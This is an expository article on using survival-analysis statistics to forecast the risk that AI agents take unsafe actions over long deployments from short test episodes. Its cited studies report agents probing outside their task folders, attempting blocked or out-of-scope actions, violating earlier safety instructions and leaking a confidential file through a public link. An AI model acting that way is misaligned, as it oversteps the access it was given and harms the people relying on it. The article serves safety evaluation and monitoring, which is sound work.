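# Predicting Unsafe Actions in Long AI Agent Runs from Short Tests

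## The prediction problem and the quantities involved

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, to act toward a goal as well as produce text. Before releasing an agent, developers run it many times on prepared tasks and count how often it does something it should not, such as deleting records without permission or reaching into systems outside its assignment. Each trial, called a test episode, has a length L, usually minutes or hours, and stops at a limit the testers set in advance. A deployment run is one continuous period of real use, and its length T can be far greater. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days (264 hours) to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for studying groups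 of agents over long periods, puts the span of operational deployment at weeks to months. The length ratio R = T/L measures how far beyond the tests a forecast must extend.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model in internal use that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

Short tests measure the fraction of episodes that contain an unsafe action. The operator of a long run needs the probability that a run R times longer contains at least one, which cannot be calculated from that fraction alone. When 1 percent of one-hour episodes are unsafe, the risk over a 100-hour run could be close to 1 percent if nearly all of it is in the opening minutes, but it could also be close to 100 percent.

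Two large experiments show that predictions can be far off when they assume the same chance of an action at every step. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), agents had 20 successive chances to take a small reward immediately or hold out for a larger one. Agents took the reward at the first step in 6.2 percent of the 84,540 runs. If that chance had applied at every step, about 72 percent of runs would have ended early by step 20, but only 17.6 percent did. Taking a reward early is harmless, so these figures don't estimate how often agents act dangerously, but the same arithmetic applies to dangerous actions.

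Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, found a similar gap for behavior closer to a safety failure. They gave 200 agents the same 18 data-analysis tasks and logged "probing", such as opening directories outside the task folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the environment blocks. Agents probed in 18 percent of tasks. If each agent had independently had an 18 percent chance of probing in each task, about 97 percent of agents would have probed at least once, but only 36 percent did. Those 72 agents probed in an average of almost nine tasks each.

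In both experiments simple compounding overstated the long-run risk. There is no general reason for the error to run in that direction.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

The terms in this section come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers and engineers use to study the time until a death or a breakdown. Here the event being timed is the first unsafe action in a run, unless stated otherwise, and testers define beforehand what counts as unsafe. The survival function S(t) is the probability that no unsafe action has occurred by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the first unsafe action occurs at time t, given that none has occurred before then. A run therefore drops out of the count after its first unsafe action, and the hazard at hour 50 describes only the runs that reached hour 50 without one.

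If time moves in steps, the hazard is an ordinary conditional probability, like the 6.2 percent at the first step in the reward experiment. A run survives 20 steps by surviving each of them in turn, so

S(20) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₂₀).

For continuous time, cut the interval from 0 to t into thin slices of width du. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − h(u)du, and the product of all these factors tends to an exponential:

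S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du.

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up from 0 to t. The chance of at least one unsafe action by time t is therefore

P(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)).

H can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. When H is small, it nearly equals the probability, and H = 0.01 gives 0.995 percent. H = 1 gives 63 percent and H = 3 gives 95 percent. The formula holds however the hazard varies over the run, and it does not require steps to be independent, because each step's hazard is already conditional on no earlier unsafe action.

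The cumulative hazard can never fall, but it need not grow without limit. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that violate a safety instruction given many turns earlier. It proves that a violation eventually occurs with probability 1 if the hazard at successive dangerous moments stays above a series of lower bounds that add up to infinity. A hazard that is always positive is not enough. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 at the first dangerous moment, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth of it at the third, and so on. These hazards sum to about 0.016, so an agent that ran for ever would have less than a 1.7 percent chance of ever violating the instruction.

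Most test episodes end without an unsafe action, and from these the tester learns only that the first one, if it was coming, would have come after L. Statisticians call such an observation censored. It still counts because it adds to the exposure, the total time (or steps, or opportunities) during which an unsafe action could have been observed. An analysis in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests automatically, found that the first unsafe behaviour came within the agent's first two turns in 54.7 percent of 170 unsafe episodes. This figure covers only failures, so it can't be converted into a rate without the safe episodes and their lengths, and it doesn't by itself show that the hazard starts high and falls.

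Censoring also has to come from the design. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, makes this a condition for estimating hazards from logs at all: the cut-off must be a horizon fixed beforehand and must not depend on what happens in the run. Suppose a tester halts episodes in which the agent has begun to look suspicious. Those are probably the episodes closest to an unsafe action, and treating them as ordinary censored observations makes the estimated hazard too low. (Runs that end because the agent finishes or gives up raise a separate difficulty.)

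### A thousand one-hour episodes

In a made-up example, testers run 1,000 one-hour episodes. The agent takes an unsafe action in 10 of them, and the other 990 are censored at hour 1. The operator plans a 100-hour run, so L = 1, T = 100 and R = 100. The share of episodes with an unsafe action is 1 percent, and inverting the formula gives H(1) = −ln(0.99), or about 0.01.

The forecast for the long run is 1 − exp(−H(100)), and the difficulty is in estimating H(100). If the first hour of a long run behaves like a one-hour test (the prefix assumption, which may not hold), then H(100) is at least 0.01, but the tests place no upper limit on it.

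| What happens after hour 1 | Growth of H from hour 1 to hour 100 | H(100) | Chance of an unsafe action in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard drops to zero | × 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| The hazard falls but persists | × 10 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| The hazard continues at its average for hour 1 | × 100 | 1 | 63% |
| The hazard rises | × 1,000 | 10 | above 99.9% |

All four rows fit the count of 10 in 1,000 equally well. Sampling error is a much smaller source of uncertainty. A 95 percent confidence interval for the one-hour share runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent, less than a factor of four, while the cumulative hazards in the table span a factor of a thousand. Running a million one-hour episodes would give an almost exact estimate of H(1) but still leave hours 2 to 100 unobserved. The times of the 10 unsafe actions within the hour are only weak evidence about the trend.

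Real agents differ in this respect. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted their models by the shape of the hazard over the 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had a spike at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, the second one late. An experimenter who stopped every run of those last two models after a few steps would have missed the second peak.

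### Hours, steps, tokens or opportunities

The length of a run, such as "100 hours", can also be measured in units other than time. Jiang and Colditz reject elapsed time because models run at different speeds, so two agents may do quite different amounts of work in an hour. They count completed tasks instead, with individual commands as a finer scale within each task. Bouke counts attempts and treats the number an agent may make as its exposure.

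Tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, are another way to measure run length. The Fermat proof shows how much this measure can differ from calendar time. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the 11-day run produced about six billion tokens, or nearly 23 million an hour. A mathematician quoted in the article calls the proof the work of an AI swarm. Many agents were working in parallel, so each calendar hour contained many agent-hours. Compared with a one-hour test of a single agent, the run's length ratio would be 264 in calendar time and much larger in tokens.

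The measure of exposure most closely tied to the danger is the number of opportunities to do harm. Shen and colleagues define hazard per "safety-critical opportunity", such as when an agent that was told to ask before deleting any email later returns to cleaning the inbox. If the hazard is at least ε at every opportunity, regardless of what happened before, then the risk over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that spends six hours reading documentation has six hours of exposure if exposure is measured by time, but perhaps none if it is measured by opportunities.

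Suppose, in the example of the 1,000 episodes, that each one-hour test contains exactly one opportunity and that the agent has a 1 percent chance of acting unsafely at every opportunity, both in the tests and in the 100-hour run. This reproduces the 10 unsafe episodes. Now suppose the 100-hour run is a software migration. For 90 hours the agent reads and rewrites code, with one opportunity an hour. For the last 10 hours it switches over live systems, with 21 opportunities an hour. That makes 90 + 210 = 300 opportunities. The hazard per opportunity stays at 0.01 throughout, but the hazard per hour rises from about 0.01 to about 0.21 in the last 10 hours because the work presents more opportunities. The chance of at least one unsafe action during the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent, whereas carrying the hourly rate forward from the tests would have given 63 percent.

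So a hazard that rises on one clock can be flat on another, and a flat hazard is easier to extrapolate to longer runs. Counting opportunities requires defining an opportunity and predicting how many a run will contain, whereas hours are easy to plan. Counting opportunities also does not guarantee a constant hazard, since Shen and colleagues expect that a longer context can raise it. The safest course is probably to log several clocks, which takes little effort, and to choose the main one before testing. Existing evaluations rarely do this. Of the benchmarks Bouke reviewed, those that place agents near a boundary and score whether they cross it each report a single rate at a fixed limit. None breaks that rate down by attempt, so it cannot be read as a hazard per attempt.

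### Which moment counts as the unsafe action

Measuring the time until an agent acts unsafely also requires an event that marks the end of that time, and unsafe conduct often stretches over several steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document. It is not obvious which of the three steps a tester should record as the time of the unsafe action.

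*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels three moments separately to train a monitor that reviews an agent's actions before they execute. The labels are equally useful for forecasting. The signal is the agent's first action that exposes concrete intent or preparation; a dangerous request from the user does not count. The boundary is the first action that carries out, attempts or materially enables the unsafe behaviour. The harm step is the first action that irreversibly changes something outside the agent, leaks information or otherwise causes the harm. The three always come in that order, but they can coincide. In the shared-file example, moving the file might be the signal, if the record shows why the agent moved it, and creating the link would be both the boundary and the harm step.

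When harm comes some time after the agent crosses the boundary, the forecast depends on which of the two events the tester counts. Suppose that in the 1,000 one-hour episodes the agent crosses the boundary at a constant rate, and that harm always follows half an hour later. Ten crossings occur during the episodes, but only about five lead to harm before the episode stops, because harm from crossings in the second half-hour would come too late to be recorded. A tester who scales up the harm count at a constant hourly rate gets H(100) = 0.5 and a risk of 39 percent. The true chance of harm within 100 hours is 63 percent. If the lag were more than an hour, the tests would record no harm and the estimated risk would be zero.

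Dating the event earlier avoids that loss but makes the date harder to agree on. Gu and colleagues call the signal, which opens the intervention window, subjective because it depends on when a reader judges the evidence sufficient, whereas the irreversible act fixes the harm step. Lin and colleagues date the event to the first action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if executed, excluding actions that merely look sensitive. On three benchmarks, two people who reviewed the records independently chose the same step in 79.6 to 88.1 percent of cases and came within one step of each other in 89.6 to 95.1 percent. A one-step error seldom changes whether an episode counts as unsafe, but it distorts estimates of the hazard's shape more, because in a five-step episode it shifts the event by a fifth of the record.

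The definition of the event must also cover blocked attempts. Gu and colleagues count an attempted irreversible operation even if the environment reports that it failed. Bouke separates attempts from effects and writes the hazard of an out-of-scope effect as e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. If a is 0.01 per hour and the test sandbox blocks nine attempts in ten, out-of-scope effects occur at a rate of 0.001 per hour in the tests. In an environment that blocks nothing, the same a gives a rate ten times higher. Timing the attempt instead of the effect reduces the sandbox's influence on the estimate but does not remove it, since Bouke points out that what an agent tries depends partly on what the environment offers and what it has already blocked. In the 1,000-episode example, the event is the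 first attempt to cross the boundary, whether or not it succeeds.

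## Assuming a constant hazard

The simplest way to forecast hours 2 to 100 from one-hour tests is to assume that the hazard stays constant. Engineers call this the exponential model. If h(t) equals a constant λ, then H(t) = λt, and the chance of reaching time t without an unsafe action is exp(−λt). *Beyond pass@1* (2026) takes this formula from aerospace and software engineering for its proposed framework for measuring AI agents' reliability. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a constant hazard to explain why agents fail more often at longer tasks, but doesn't claim that the rate is precisely constant.

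The same model follows from a fixed chance of failure at each step. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. Its chance of surviving t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to exp(−Kpt), so λ = Kp. For an agent, the inputs could be tool calls or opportunities to do harm. The hourly hazard is constant only if K and p both stay constant or their changes offset each other. In the software migration described earlier, K rose but p did not.

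### Estimating the rate

Suppose the testers see d unsafe actions in a total exposure of E hours, counting each episode up to its first unsafe action or its time limit. An episode with an unsafe action at time t contributes λ exp(−λt) to the likelihood, which is the probability of the data regarded as a function of λ. A clean episode contributes exp(−λL). Multiplying all the contributions gives

λᵈ exp(−λE),

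which is largest at λ = d/E. The estimated hazard is the number of events divided by the exposure.

In the running example, the 990 clean episodes contribute 990 hours. The other 10 contribute about 5 more if their unsafe actions are spread evenly over the hour, so E is close to 1,000 hours and λ is about 0.01 per hour. Then H(100) = 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the risk over the 100-hour run is about 63 percent.

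Ten events is a small count, and another batch of 1,000 episodes might produce 6 or 15. Under the model the count follows roughly a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm of the estimated rate has a standard error of about 1/√d, here 0.32. An approximate 95 percent interval therefore divides and multiplies the estimate by exp(1.96 × 0.316), or 1.86. The hazard lies between 0.0054 and 0.0186 per hour, H(100) between 0.54 and 1.86, and the 100-hour risk between 42 and 84 percent. (The exact Poisson calculation gives 38 to 84 percent.)

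More testing narrows this interval. With 100 unsafe actions in 10,000 episodes, it would run from 56 to 70 percent. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of unsafe actions observed, and not for the possibility that the hazard changes after the first hour.

### When every test is clean

If no episode contains an unsafe action, d/E is zero, which should not be used as a forecast. An upper limit on the hazard is more useful. At a constant hazard λ, the chance of no unsafe actions in E hours is exp(−λE). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives λ = ln(20)/E, or about 3/E. Any higher hazard would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing no unsafe actions, so 3/E is an upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/E.

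Medicine has long used the version for separate trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n patients without one, where n is above 30, the risk per patient could still be as high as 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out a harm rate of 1 percent takes 299 trials without harm. The trials have to be approximately independent, so 299 near-copies of one scenario would not qualify.

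If all 1,000 one-hour episodes had been clean, the upper limit on the hazard would be 0.003 per hour. Over 100 hours, that gives a cumulative hazard of 0.3, so the risk could be as high as 26 percent. Lowering the limit on the 100-hour risk to 1 percent would take about 30,000 clean hours, roughly 300 times the length of the deployment run.

Such a limit makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95 percent bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. The alternative is a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution over possible hazards, but priors meant to express ignorance can give different forecasts. After 1,000 clean hours, a flat prior on λ gives a 100-hour risk of about 9 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives a little under 5 percent.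 An operator comparing expected losses would get different answers from these two figures and from the upper limit's 26 percent, though all three use the same clean tests and assume a constant hazard.

A clean record of n trials is also weak evidence about harm rates well below 1/n. Kaur calculates that 520 clean trials should raise the odds of a 0.5 percent harm rate over a 1 percent rate by a factor of almost 14, but the odds of a 0.05 percent rate over a 0.1 percent rate by a factor of only 1.3.

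When harm requires several successes in order, the conclusions a clean test record supports also depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent at each milestone ten times, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, that number falls to 10. An agent that saves its work to disk is probably nearer the second case. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues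 point out that the tests don't check this.

### How much exposure very low rates require

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied this arithmetic to software for aircraft and other systems that lives depend on. They used a typical requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. With a constant hazard, that corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than 1.1 million years. If ten thousand copies of the system ran at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

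Even that would be a weak test. If it stops at the first failure and has a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good system, it has a more than 50 percent chance of accepting one ten times worse. Reducing the chance of accepting the worse system to a couple of percent requires waiting for three failures, which raises the expected length of the test with 10,000 copies to 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of this order, below 10⁻⁹ per hour, prompted the paper they submitted on the problem in 1990.

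These figures assume a constant hazard. Butler and Finelli use an exponential distribution "for simplicity", and they add that a failure probability that varies over the mission would need even more testing. Testers would have to put the system into states typical of each point in the mission and estimate the failure rate separately at each one.

AI agents are much easier to copy than flight computers. A developer with enough computing power could run 1,000 copies at once and collect 30,000 hours of exposure in 30 hours. If the hazard is constant, one-hour episodes can supply that exposure.

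### Why episode length drops out

The likelihood λᵈ exp(−λE) contains the number of unsafe actions and the total exposure. It doesn't contain the length of the episodes. So 1,000 clean one-hour episodes and 10 clean hundred-hour episodes both amount to 1,000 hours, and both give an upper limit of 0.003 per hour. (When unsafe actions do occur, the hours after the first one in an episode don't count. At a hazard of 0.01 per hour, 10 hundred-hour episodes would supply only about 632 hours on average, and the testers would have to start fresh ones to make up the rest.)

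The equivalence between long and short episodes holds because a constant hazard does not depend on how long the agent has been running. An agent that has gone 99 hours without an unsafe action is as likely to get through the next hour safely as one that has just started. The testers have assumed this, since they have never observed a hundredth hour. The choice between long and short episodes matters only when the hazard might change during a run.

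Samaniego and Chong (1999) describe the same trade-off for equipment tests in *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests Based on Exponential Life Testing*, a chapter in a National Research Council volume on defence testing. Under the exponential model, testing more items at once shortens the test without otherwise changing its performance. They attribute this to "a tacit assumption of the correctness of the exponential model" and warn that the practice can be highly misleading when the assumption is false.

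A constant hazard is a doubtful assumption for agents. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) models an agent that runs in a loop with a fixed chance of an unsafe outcome on each pass, but calls the fixed chance a modelling assumption. The agent's memory, the state of its environment and any progress an attacker has made all carry over between passes, so the risk can change from one pass to the next. Assuming a constant hazard can also overstate risk. A guardrail that follows fixed rules blocks the same attack every time, so repeating the attack adds no risk.

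*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of agents' steps falls from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and presents this as evidence of a rising hazard. The steps are ordinary task decisions, so the errors are not unsafe actions. The study also finds that agents tend to make their first error about a third of the way through a run and rarely recover from it. Many later steps are therefore taken by agents that have already gone wrong, and their errors would lower the average even if the hazard of a first error stayed constant.

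### A rising hazard and a test that stops early

Samaniego and Chong report a 1961 calculation by the statisticians Zelen and Dannemiller that shows how large an error the assumption can cause. In it, engineers use a test designed for a constant hazard on items whose hazard rises. They put 28 items on test, stop at the 14th failure, and estimate the mean life as the total running time of all 28 items divided by 14. They want a mean life of 1,000 hours, and they set the pass mark so that, under a constant hazard, a product with a mean life of only 500 hours has a 10 percent chance of passing.

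Zelen and Dannemiller then let the lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, whose hazard is proportional to time raised to the power k − 1, where k is the shape parameter. When k is 1, the hazard is constant. The true mean life is 500 hours in every row.

| Weibull shape | How the hazard changes | Chance that the bad product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 10% |
| 1.5 | rises as the square root of time | 46.3% |
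| 3 | rises as the square of time | 98.5% |

At shape 3, where the hazard rises as the square of time, the test passes almost everything it should reject. By a rough calculation, the 14th failure comes at about hour 490, when the 14 surviving items have each logged that many hours. Under a constant hazard, those survivors would last another 500 hours on average, the same as new items. At shape 3, most of them are close to failing, but the test stops before they do. The hours they have logged raise the estimated mean life to about 850 hours, well above the pass mark of 676.

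Stopping the test early causes most of the harm. When the engineers let every item run until it fails, the same kind of test does better than planned at both 500 and 1,000 hours, even at shape 3, though it still passes products with means in between too often. At a true mean of 750 hours, the chance of passing rises from 61.5 to 83.7 percent. Short tests of agents are much worse in this respect. Observation ends before failure for half the items in the 28-item test, and for 990 of the 1,000 episodes in the running example.

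Samaniego and Chong suggest plotting the failure times to look for departures from a constant hazard. This is sensible but has limits. In one of six simulated experiments with 20 items of shape 3, all followed to failure, the departure was much less clear from the plot than in the other five. A plot of the 10 events in the running example would show a departure even less clearly.

### Which way the error runs

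Some of the constant-hazard forecast survives without a constant hazard. Consider the average hazard up to time t, which is H(t)/t. Suppose it never rises as the run goes on. Then the average over the whole deployment run is no higher than the average over the test period:

H(T)/T ≤ H(L)/L, and therefore H(T) ≤ R × H(L).

The right-hand side is the constant-hazard forecast, which is now an upper bound. In the running example, H(1) is about 0.01 and R is 100, so H(100) is at most 1 and the risk is at most 63 percent. The upper 95 percent limit on a count of 10 is about 17, so allowing for sampling error raises the bound on the risk to 82 percent.

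If the average hazard never falls, both inequalities reverse. H(100) is then at least 1, so the risk is at least 63 percent, or at least 42 percent after allowing for sampling error. H(100) has no upper bound, because the hazard can rise by any amount after hour 1.

The limit from a clean record also holds if the average hazard never rises. The chance that n episodes of length L are all clean is exp(−nH(L)) whatever the shape of the hazard, so 1,000 clean one-hour episodes give H(1) ≤ 0.003. If the average hazard never rises, H(100) is at most 100 times that limit, or 0.3, which gives the same 26 percent as before. If the average hazard never falls, a clean record gives a lower bound of zero on H(100) and no upper bound.

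The condition is weaker than requiring that the hazard never rise. The average keeps falling as long as the current hazard is below the average so far, so the hazard can rise modestly after a high start. For example, if the hazard is 0.01 in the first hour, 0.001 for the next nine, and 0.0015 from then on, it rises at hour 10, but the average at that point is 0.0019 and continues to fall. A large late rise, like the second peak that two models showed in the delayed-reward experiment, can break the condition. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds that, for some tasks, agents accumulate more hazard of failing in the second half of a stretch of steps than in the first, so the average rises. The bound also depends on the prefix assumption.

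Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*, proved that the pattern Zelen and Dannemiller had calculated for the Weibull distribution holds more generally. The usual constant-hazard estimate of mean life is too high on average if the true hazard rises, and too low if it falls. This holds for tests that stop after a set number of failures and, with some conditions, for tests that stop at a fixed time, as agent evaluations do. Many of the results require only that the average hazard rises or falls. Overestimating mean life means underestimating the hazard, so the bias makes the long-run forecast too low when the hazard rises and too high when it falls, which is the same direction as the bounds.

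The error reverses direction for runs shorter than the test. Barlow and Proschan show that when the hazard rises, a test that assumes a constant hazard tends to protect the buyer if the concern is early failures and the producer if the target is mean life. For agents, if the hazard rises over a one-hour test, spreading the events evenly over the hour overstates the risk in the first ten minutes and understates it at hour 50.

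They also showed that in a test of n items that stops at the r-th failure, a rising hazard can inflate the estimated mean life by a factor of up to n/r. This factor is at most 2 for a test of 28 items that stops at the 14th failure, and at most 100 for a test of 1,000 items that stops at the 10th. For a fixed number of failures, the bias grows with the number of items on test, so testers facing a rising hazard make their estimate worse when they add items to finish sooner.

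## The Weibull model and the growth of shape uncertainty

Knowing that the average hazard rises or falls over a run gives a bound on the long-run risk in one direction. A forecast also needs a figure for how fast the hazard changes. The Weibull model, which Zelen and Dannemiller used to show how badly a constant-hazard test can fail, expresses the change as a single number, the shape parameter k. Its cumulative hazard is

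H(t) = (t/s)ᵏ,

where s is a scale in hours. Because H(s) = 1, s is the time by which 63 percent of runs contain an unsafe action. The hazard is the slope of H, which is (k/s)(t/s)ᵏ⁻¹. It falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant at 1 and rises above 1. Dividing H(T) by H(L) removes s and leaves the forecasting formula:

H(T) = H(L) × Rᵏ.

Rescaling time leads to the same formula. Samaniego and Chong note that a Weibull lifetime raised to the power k has an exponential distribution, so the hazard is constant when time is measured as tᵏ instead of t. On that scale, a one-hour test lasts one unit for any k. A 100-hour run lasts 25 units if k is 0.7, 100 if k is 1 and 398 if k is 1.3.

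In the running example, 10 of 1,000 one-hour episodes are unsafe, so H(1) is about 0.01. These are the forecasts for the 100-hour run:

| Shape k | Hazard at hour 100 compared with hour 1 | H(100) | Risk over 100 hours | Of 10 unsafe actions in the tests, number expected in the first half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | a quarter | 0.25 | 22% | 6.2 |
| 1 | the same | 1.0 | 63% | 5.0 |
| 1.3 | four times | 4.0 | 98% | 4.1 |

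The last column shows that the results of a one-hour test would look much the same under each of these forecasts. Moving one in ten unsafe actions from the second half of the hour to the first lowers the forecast risk from 63 percent to roughly 22 percent, and moving one in ten the other way raises it to roughly 98 percent.

The Weibull model is useful here mainly because it adds only one parameter, the shape k, to the constant-hazard model, which is the case k = 1. It therefore shows the least that testers would have to learn to drop the assumption of a constant hazard. Engineers like the model partly because of a theoretical argument, but that argument is a weaker reason to use it for agents. Samaniego and Chong explain that the model tends to fit well when a system fails as soon as the weakest of its many components does. An agent's run is similar in that a single bad choice among many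 opportunities makes it unsafe. But those opportunities are not a batch of similar parts, and no theory of this kind determines an agent's hazard at hour 100.

### Estimating k from the times of unsafe actions

The number of unsafe episodes gives H(L). Only the times at which the unsafe actions occurred carry information about k. As long as unsafe actions are rare, the chance of one by time t is almost equal to H(t). Given that an episode contains an unsafe action, the chance that it came before time t is therefore close to

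H(t)/H(L) = (t/L)ᵏ.

Now take the quantity y = ln(L/t), which is zero for an unsafe action at the very end of the episode and large for one near the start. It exceeds a value x when t is less than L exp(−x), and the probability of that is exp(−kx). So y has an exponential distribution with rate k. The best estimate of a constant rate is the number of events divided by their total, as in the previous section, and with d unsafe actions at times t₁ to t_d this gives

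k̂ = d / Σ ln(L/tᵢ),

where the hat marks an estimate. Its standard error is about k/√d.

Suppose the 10 unsafe actions in the running example came at minutes 5, 7, 12, 19, 24, 31, 38, 44, 50 and 56. The logarithms add up to 9.99, so k̂ is 1.00 and the forecast is 63 percent. The early events contribute most of the sum. If the first event had come four minutes earlier, at minute 1, k̂ would be 0.86 and the forecast would drop to 41 percent. Moving the last event four minutes earlier instead would change k̂ by less than 0.01.

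Uncertainty about when an unsafe action happened, like the disagreements between Lin and colleagues' two reviewers, therefore has little effect on the forecast late in an episode, but near the start it can change the forecast by tens of percentage points. An action logged at time zero makes the sum infinite and k̂ zero, so testers need time steps fine enough to avoid logging actions at zero.

Some evaluations record only whether each episode passed or failed. If all the episodes have the same length, these records contain no information about k, however many failures they include. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with a US Navy stock of missiles. Of 1,940 rocket motors fired, three had failed, and in each case the engineers knew only that the fault had developed some time before launch. They could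 still estimate a shape because the motors had been launched at different ages.

With 10 events, the standard error of k is about a third of k. A more exact interval comes from the fact that 2kΣ ln(L/tᵢ) follows a chi-square distribution with 2d degrees of freedom. The 95 percent interval for k runs from

k̂ × χ²(0.025; 2d)/(2d) to k̂ × χ²(0.975; 2d)/(2d),

where χ²(q; 2d) is the value below which a fraction q of that distribution lies. For d = 10 the two multipliers are 0.48 and 1.71. An estimate of 1 is thus compatible with a hazard that falls by a factor of 11 between hour 1 and hour 100 and with one that rises by a factor of 26. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds*, a page in an online reference for reliability engineers, has 2(d − 1) in the denominator where this formula has 2d. Its version is correct for an estimate that already includes a correction for bias, but would make both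 limits too high if applied to k̂ as defined here.

The bias makes k̂ too large on average by a factor of d/(d − 1), or 11 percent for 10 events. *Determining the Sample Size for a Life Test*, by the reliability software company ReliaSoft, reports simulations in which every item runs until it fails. The average estimate was about 43 percent too high with 5 items, 17 percent with 10 and 2 percent with 100. In the running example, correcting the estimate changes k from 1 to 0.9. This correction is small compared with the standard error, but it lowers the 100-hour forecast from 63 to 47 percent, a difference an operator would notice.

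### How the error grows with the length ratio

Taking logarithms of the forecasting formula gives

ln H(T) = ln H(L) + k ln R.

The first term depends on how many episodes were unsafe, and the second on when the unsafe actions occurred. The two errors are independent because the count carries no information about k, and the times, given the count, carry none about H(L). *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* (2018) shows that the likelihood for a machine repaired after each failure separates in the same way, into one factor for the shape and another for the expected number of failures. A batch of short episodes with few unsafe actions behaves almost like one such machine.

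The standard error of ln H(L) is about 1/√d, and that of k is about k/√d. Adding the squares gives the standard error of the forecast:

SE of ln H(T) ≈ √[(1 + k²(ln R)²)/d].

For d = 10, k = 1 and R = 100, ln R is 4.6 and the standard error is 1.49. An approximate 95 percent interval multiplies and divides the estimate of H(100) by exp(1.96 × 1.49), or 18.6. The interval for the cumulative hazard runs from 0.054 to 18.6, which corresponds to a risk over 100 hours of between 5 percent and nearly 100 percent. If the testers had assumed a constant hazard by fixing k at 1, the same data would have given a factor of only 1.86 and a risk of between 42 and 84 percent.

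The table shows the same calculation for other length ratios, with k equal to 1.

| Length ratio R | Factor each way with 10 unsafe actions | Unsafe actions needed for a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 51 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 178 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 390 |

In the running example, 178 unsafe actions would take about 17,800 episodes. With k fixed at 1, eight unsafe actions would be enough at any length ratio, or about 800 episodes. Beyond a ratio of about 2.7, where k ln R exceeds 1, the shape contributes more to the error than the count does. (Longer episodes also reduce the error, because they reduce R.)

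The error also grows with k. With 10 events and R = 100, the factor is about 8 if k is 0.7 and 43 if k is 1.3. Forecasts are therefore least precise when the hazard rises, which is also when a long run is most dangerous.

An estimate of k that is precise enough for an engineer can still be too rough for this purpose. In ReliaSoft's example, the planner has to run 31 items to failure to get an upper confidence limit on k that is less than 1.5 times the lower one, with each limit at 90 percent confidence. If the limits are 0.82 and 1.22, the corresponding forecasts for H(100) differ by a factor of 100 to the power 0.4, which is more than 6, even without any error in the count.

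### Where the approximation fails

The formula for k̂ relies on unsafe actions being rare within a test episode. When they are common, many runs drop out of the count early, so the first unsafe actions bunch toward the start even if the hazard is constant. For example, if the hazard is constant and 63 percent of test episodes are unsafe, the formula gives about 0.79 instead of 1, even with plenty of data. Maximizing the full Weibull likelihood corrects this because it also uses the clean episodes to estimate k. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the difference between the two estimates is negligible.

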